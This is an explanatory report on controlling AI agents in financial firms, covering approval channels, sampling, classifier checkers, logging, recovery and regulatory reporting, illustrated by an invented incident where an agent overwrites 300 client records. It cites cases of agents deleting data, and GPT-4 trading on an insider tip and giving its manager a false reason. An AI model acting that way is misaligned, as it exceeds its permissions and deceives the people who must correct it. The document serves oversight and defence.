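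After the PocketOS deletion, Crane wanted hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself. For a payment, the approver's banking app could show the payee, account number and amount, taken from the payment system, and her approval would release only that payment. EU rules on online payments already similarly tie the customer's authentication to a specific amount and payee. Without such a link, an agent could get approval for £900 and send £9,000. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if any detail changes after the review.

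The agent must not be able to access the channel used to approve its actions. A code sent by email offers no protection if the agent can read the approver's inbox. Robinhood, the US broker, gives customers the option of approving each card purchase their agents make, according to Adoni. Based on the Mills Review, Freshfields expects firms to demand human confirmation at every step of a transaction if they can't settle who pays for a third-party agent's mistake.

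A separate channel confirms that a person approved the payment, but not that she read the details. If she gets 100 approval requests a day on her phone, she may soon approve them as automatically as Anthropic's testers did. The firm should therefore save this method for actions such as large payments and changes to bank details.

### Checking a sample

Sampling stops very few errors. If the illustrative firm checks a random 100 of its 1,900 reversible actions each day, the sample will contain one wrong action every two days on average, while about nine a day go through unchecked. But the firm can use the sample to estimate how often the agent is wrong. If a model update doubles the error rate, the sample will contain about one error a day, though the firm may need a couple of weeks to distinguish that from chance.

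The sample needs to be random. Reviewers who pick the entries that look odd will find more errors, but they won't learn how many ordinary-looking entries are wrong. A firm can use both methods if it keeps their results separate.

### A second model as the checker

Anthropic also tested an AI classifier on the dangerous commands from its experiment. The classifier blocked 89% of them and didn't get worse as sessions went on. People caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

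A classifier can often recognise a mass deletion from the command alone. But it would need the bank statement and the supplier's history to judge whether £600 belongs in miscellaneous expense, so we can infer little about bookkeeping from the 89% figure.

A checking agent can also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If it can see that unsupported balancing entries were accepted last month, it might treat them as a precedent and accept this month's. Models tend to rate their own output more highly than other work, so a checker built on the same model as the bookkeeping agent might approve the agent's wrong explanation and object to the human bookkeeper's correction.

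A second model is still useful where there is too much work for people to check and the question is too open for a fixed program, such as whether an invoice's description fits the expense account. The second model should preferably come from a different developer and be given the source documents but not the first agent's reasoning. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of research on how people work with AI, used a Claude model to audit decisions by GPT models. The auditor agreed with 90% of the decisions on which papers to screen in and 83% of those made after full review. A firm would benefit mostly from the disagreements, which show a person where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence because both models may be wrong.

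Suppose the illustrative firm has a second model check the 1,900 reversible actions, and it flags two-thirds of the errors along with 1% of the correct actions. A person could review the resulting 25 or so flags a day in just over two hours, at five minutes each. If the reviewer judges them all correctly, about three errors a day get through, slightly fewer than when people spent 15 seconds on every action. The firm would have to measure both rates on its own entries, and again whenever either model changes. It should also let the checker block or flag an action but never release an irreversible one, so that a person still sees each payment even if both models make the same mistake.

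## How does a firm detect, undo and report a wrong action?

Permission limits and human approval stop many of an agent's wrong actions, but some get through. The firm then has to notice the mistake, stop the agent, find out what it changed, repair the records and decide whom to tell.

In an invented example, a UK wealth manager with 2,400 clients uses an agent to update addresses and bank details from forms that clients send in. A more cautious firm would have let the agent only draft these changes. On Friday 9 April 2027, an employee accidentally saves a client list from 2024 in the folder for new forms. Between 18:10 and 18:14, the agent overwrites 300 client records with outdated details from the list. At 18:30, the firm's scheduled payment run sends nine withdrawals, worth £46,000 in total, to bank accounts that the clients no longer use.

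### Noticing the mistake

A firm can detect wrong cash entries by comparing its ledger with the bank's statement, which the agent can't edit. A program should fetch the statement directly from the bank, since an agent that passes on the figures could also get them wrong. Ren and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose records show 3,000 shares when the broker's statement shows 2,800. They found no study that plants errors in an agent's books and tests whether such a comparison catches them.

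The bank statement wouldn't reveal Friday's mistake, because the nine amounts are right and only the destinations are wrong. The firm needs a different check for client details. It can text the client's previous phone number whenever bank details change, or have a program compare each night's client list with the previous night's.

An alert on unusual volume is faster. The wealth manager normally changes fewer than 20 records an hour, so it set an alert for more than 50 changes in ten minutes. The agent changes 75 a minute and sets off the alert after about 40 seconds. The head of client operations, who owns the agent, gets the message at 18:11 but doesn't read it until 18:40. If the alert had also suspended the agent's credential, the agent would have damaged about 50 records, and probably only one or two payments would have gone to the wrong place. For deletions, the firm can set the limit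 at one, because an agent should rarely delete anything.

Automated surveillance can flag activity only in the systems that send it data. The FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000 after the bank introduced a new trading platform and its automated surveillance missed a significant volume of the trades, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

Volume alerts also miss errors that build up slowly. In the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe, the agents kept applying an outdated policy and asked customers for checks that were no longer needed. Internal audit or routine observation revealed the faults that mattered most, rather than security testing. Firms can't rely on losses to reveal errors either. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers changed a trading agent's decisions, but the median loss from a successful attack was zero.

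### Stopping the agent

At 18:42 the head of client operations revokes the agent's credential before closing the program. If she closed the program first, a scheduler might restart it, or a second copy on another machine might keep using the same credential. After she revokes it, new requests fail wherever they come from, although some systems accept an existing token for a few more minutes. She also saves the text the agent was working from before she closes the program, because some wrappers discard it on exit.

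Revoking the credential doesn't cancel requests that other systems have already accepted, so she also pauses outgoing payments and holds Monday's client statements, 300 of which would have gone to the wrong addresses.

The agent may also have left work half finished. The old list had 420 rows, so 120 records are untouched, which does no harm here. It would matter more if the agent had been paying 40 bills and had stopped after sending the 23rd request but before getting a reply. The bank may or may not have made that payment, and an agent that starts again from the 23rd bill could pay it twice. Someone has to check the bank's records before the agent restarts. The firm can also give each payment a unique reference and use a payment system that rejects a second request with the same reference.

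### What the log has to contain

To find the cause, the firm needs a record of what the agent read as well as what it changed.

| What to record | Friday's incident |
|---|---|
| The agent's identity | Its own account, and the name of its owner |
| Model version and settings | The model's release date and the standing instructions in force |
| Instruction | "Update client details from the new forms", with the time and the person who wrote it |
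| Data the agent saw | The 2024 list, with its file name, date and contents |
| Tool call | A request at 18:12 to change one client's bank details |
| Result | The old details, the new details and the software's confirmation |
| Approver | None, because the firm let the agent make these changes alone |

Without the row on data, the log would show 300 valid-looking updates but not the reason for them. Each line also needs a client or case number. Guda and colleagues' system logged its tool calls, but nobody could match them to decisions about individual applicants. When several agents worked on one case, Guda and colleagues had to record the messages between the agents to see which document had influenced the outcome.

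The wrapper or another ordinary program should write the log where the agent can't edit it. Ren and colleagues treat any record that an agent can rewrite as the agent's own account, however detailed.

The firm can use the same log to trace the consequences, from the old list to the 300 records and then to everything that used them, in this case nine payments and the held statements. It can leave a share purchase for one of these clients in place because the purchase didn't use the address or bank details.

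### Why the agent's explanation isn't evidence

If the head of client operations asked the agent why it used the old list, its answer would be weak evidence, as at PocketOS. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, received an insider tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a false reason. In another study, models classified financial data and explained which inputs had mattered, but different inputs had driven their answers.

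She can learn more by rerunning the job on a test copy of the client list. One rerun isn't enough, because a model may act differently on identical inputs. In a study of more than 4,700 reruns of financial tasks, leading models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. Some small models almost always repeated theirs, but were only 20% to 42% accurate. Suppose she runs the job 20 times with the 2024 list in the folder and 20 times without it. If the agent overwrites good records in 18 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the 2024 list almost certainly caused the error. She must use the same model version in every run as in the original job, or she will be testing a different agent.

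The cause of a failure is harder to find when several agents pass work to one another. On a benchmark of failed jobs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the step that caused the failure only 14.2% of the time.

Ren and colleagues reviewed the main supervisory texts in November 2026 and found that none prescribes a record format for agents or a way for examiners to test an agent's account of its decisions. They also looked for studies that recorded an agent's inputs, its reasoning, the link between each order and its purpose, the model version and any human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three.

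Under one proposal, ordinary software would keep the records, rerun decisions and compare the books with outside sources. A second agent would then draft an account of what happened, and a person would sign it off. This saves reading time, but each statement in the draft must cite a record that somebody can check.

### Rule 17a-4's two options

US brokers already have detailed rules on protecting electronic records. Under SEC Rule 17a-4, a broker can keep required records in write-once storage, where nobody can change or erase them. Since 2023 it has also been able to use a system with an audit trail, from which it can re-create the original of any record that someone has changed or deleted. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide, lists what the audit trail must include:

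- every change to a record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record
- the identity of the individual who did it, if applicable
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original

If the wealth manager were a US broker, and the rule covered the overwritten records, either option should let it recover the originals, but neither would have stopped the payment run from using the wrong details in the meantime. The requirement to identify "the individual" also fits agents poorly. If an agent uses an employee's login, the trail will show the name of someone who may not have been working at the time, so the broker should record both the agent and the person responsible for it.

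Rule 17a-4 covers the broker's required records but, as Ren and colleagues note, doesn't settle whether these include an agent's instructions, the documents it retrieved or its memory. The industry would like to keep fewer records. SIFMA, the brokers' trade body, asks the SEC in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* to clarify which communications firms must retain. One proposal, set out by the law firm Gibson Dunn, would exclude "inputs to and outputs from AI platforms and tools". Two recordkeeping proposals were on the SEC's agenda for October 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Even if the SEC agreed to the exclusion, a broker that discarded its agents' instructions would struggle to explain the agents' mistakes.

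### Restoring the right records

The wealth manager's software kept running on Friday, so nothing looks broken, but the firm can't safely pay anyone until it knows which records are wrong. The DFSA paper from October 2026 calls the goal "trusted recovery", which means restoring critical operations with "confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records". The paper is research, not guidance, but it usefully treats finishing incomplete work and reconciling the results as part of recovery.

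To recover, the firm needs a backup that the agent can't reach. Unlike PocketOS's backups, it should be stored separately from the live data, preferably where it can't be deleted for a fixed period. The firm also has to practise restoring it, because a backup job can finish without errors every night and still produce a file that won't open. Australia's financial regulators named "backup integrity and tested recovery arrangements" among their areas of focus, according to Financial Standard's *ASIC, APRA urge finance sector to demonstrate AI threat response*.

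Restoring a whole database from a backup can erase correct changes made since the backup. The wealth manager's last backup ran at 02:00 on Friday. Staff correctly changed 85 records during the day, and the agent later overwrote 12 of them. Restoring the whole database would lose all 85 changes, while restoring only the 300 damaged records from the backup would lose 12. The firm can keep all 85 by restoring the damaged records from the log, which holds the details each record contained just before the agent changed it. It should try this on a copy first and compare a sample with the clients' original forms.

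To undo a wrong action in a ledger, the firm would post reversing entries so that the mistake stays visible. It also has to clear any notes the agent keeps between sessions, because corrupted notes could lead the agent to repeat the error after the firm has repaired the database.

### What the firm can't take back

The firm can ask its bank to recover the nine payments. UK banks must make reasonable efforts to recover them, but they don't always succeed. The wealth manager is fairly lucky, because the old accounts belonged to the same clients. Some of those accounts will have closed, so the payments will be returned. But one account is held jointly with a client's former husband, who may have spent the money by Monday.

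If an agent sends a client's file to the wrong person, the firm can ask the recipient to delete it but can't be sure that they have. The firm also can't take back a submitted tax return; it can only amend it.

A delay before an action takes effect gives the firm time to cancel it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that trade and pay, describes systems that hold a payment in escrow until a checker has inspected what the buyer received. In some of them the checker is another agent, which an attacker could also compromise. The wealth manager could more simply block withdrawals for 24 hours after any change of bank details. This would have stopped all nine payments, although clients who really had changed banks would wait a day longer for their money.

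### When the regulator has to know

New UK rules on reporting incidents take effect on 18 March 2027. Until then, most firms report under a general duty to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know. That duty sets no deadline in hours, though payment firms already have to report incidents within four hours.

Under the new rules, an operational incident is an event that disrupts a firm's operations and either interrupts a service to someone outside the firm or affects the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of that person's data. The firm must report the incident if it reasonably believes that it poses a risk:

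- of intolerable harm to consumers, from which they can't easily recover
- to the financial health of the firm itself or of others in the market
- to the stability or integrity of markets, or to public trust in the UK's financial system

The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) says that firms should report as soon as practicable, and no later than 24 hours after deciding that an incident meets a threshold. Around 90% of firms will use a short form with ten required questions. The rest, including banks and payment firms, must update their report and finish it within 30 working days of resolving the incident.

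The table compares these rules with others that could apply to a different kind of firm after the same accident. It assumes that managers read the alert at 18:40 on Friday and decide at 21:00 that the incident is serious enough to report.

| Rule | Trigger | Time limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK incident rules, most firms | Incident meets a threshold | 24 hours after deciding so | Saturday 21:00 |
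| UK incident rules, payment firms | Incident meets a threshold | 4 hours after first detection | Friday 22:11, counting from the alert |
| EU's DORA | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | Saturday 01:00 |
| US bank incident rule | Material disruption to the bank or its customers, or a reasonable likelihood of it | 36 hours after deciding so | Sunday 09:00 |
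| SEC Regulation S-P, brokers and advisers | Unauthorised access to or use of sensitive customer information | Tell the customers within 30 days of becoming aware | 9 May |
| SEC Rule 17a-11, brokers | Required books aren't current | Same day, then a report on the repair within 48 hours | Friday |
| UK data protection law | Breach likely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Monday 18:40 |

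DORA also requires an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial report, and a final report a month after that. Many smaller EU firms can move a weekend deadline to noon on the next working day, but banks can't do this for the initial and intermediate reports.

### Does an agent's error count?

None of these rules was written for agents, so firms have to work out whether an agent's error fits the definitions. The UK definition doesn't depend on who or what caused the incident. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who uploads the wrong payment file, which leads to incorrect settlement instructions and misplaced customer funds. The same error by an agent would presumably count too. It's less clear whether an agent "disrupts the firm's operations" if it changes 300 records unnoticed and everything keeps running.

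Whether the event meets the reporting threshold is harder to judge. About 43% of respondents to the FCA's question on its proposed thresholds disagreed with them, and some asked for numbers. The FCA refused because firms differ so much in size, and it also refused to set a higher bar for data loss. One of its examples for payment firms involves more than 5,000 users, far more than the 300 clients in this case. But the wealth manager has corrupted one client record in eight, and some of the nine people may need their withdrawals for rent or care fees. Its managers decide to report, though another firm could reasonably decide not to. If the alert had cut the agent off before the payment run and the firm had restored the records that evening, the event would count as a near miss under the FCA's guidance, and the firm would only have to consider whether the general duty to inform the FCA applied.

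DORA is clearer because its criteria include numbers. An incident that affects a critical service is generally major if it also meets two other tests. One test is whether it affects more than 10% of the service's clients, and the agent has affected 12.5%. Another is damage to critical data, so an EU firm would probably have to report. But DORA defines an incident partly by whether it compromises the security of a system, and a lawyer could argue that an agent using its own valid credential hasn't done that.

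The US bank rule covers actual harm to the integrity of information, even without an attacker, but 300 customers would rarely be a material share of a bank's customer base. Regulation S-P is the least certain to apply, because the agent had permission to open the records and nobody outside the firm has seen them. If the firm had posted statements to the old addresses, strangers might have read them, and the case for telling customers would be much stronger. UK data protection law is simpler to apply because its definition of a breach includes accidental alteration and loss.

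The FCA's form also has no obvious category for incidents caused by an agent. The options for an incident's origin are internal (a resource the firm employs directly), external, third party, unknown and other. A firm whose own agent runs on a vendor's model could justify several of these answers. The question is optional on the short form, so the FCA may find it hard to count the incidents agents cause unless firms explain the agent's role in the description.

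### From Friday evening to closure

| Time | What the wealth manager does |
|---|---|
| Friday 18:40 | Reads the alert |
| 18:42 | Revokes the credential, closes the program, pauses payments and statements |
| 18:55 | Asks the bank to recover the nine payments |
| 20:30 | Confirms from the log and the backup that 300 records are wrong |
| 21:00 | Decides that the incident is reportable |
| Saturday 09:00 | Phones the nine clients and pays those who need the money at once |
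| 11:00 | Restores the 300 records after a trial on a copy |
| 14:00 | Reports to the FCA, seven hours before the deadline |
| Monday 12:00 | Reports to the data protection regulator and releases the statements |
| Thursday | Has recovered £42,000 and bears the other £4,000 itself |
| 30 April | Closes the incident |

The wealth manager also has to check whether it sent anyone else the wrong details. FCA rules require a firm to tell the regulator immediately if it learns that it may have supplied false or inaccurate information, and to correct that information. The literal wording covers even the adviser whose capital was understated by £450 because its agent posted £600 to the wrong account. Lawyers have a similar duty to correct false statements they made to a court. A US tax preparer who discovers an error in a client's return must tell the client about the error and its consequences.

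Prompt correction doesn't excuse the failure that caused the error. U K Insurance reported a mistake in its regulatory figures as soon as it found it and did a lot to put things right, according to Simmons & Simmons. The Prudential Regulation Authority still treated the breaches as serious, because they had made its data on the insurer unreliable. Concealment is worse, as when the Bank of London and its parent misrepresented their capital, partly with falsified documents. The regulator fined them £2 million and would have fined them £12 million if they could have afforded it.

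The FCA's form distinguishes a resolved incident from a closed one. The wealth manager resolves its incident on Saturday, when the records are right and payments can resume. It can close the incident only after it has reviewed what happened and fixed the remaining weaknesses. By 30 April, the agent can only draft changes to client details, the volume alert automatically suspends the agent's credential, and new bank details trigger a 24-hour hold on withdrawals.
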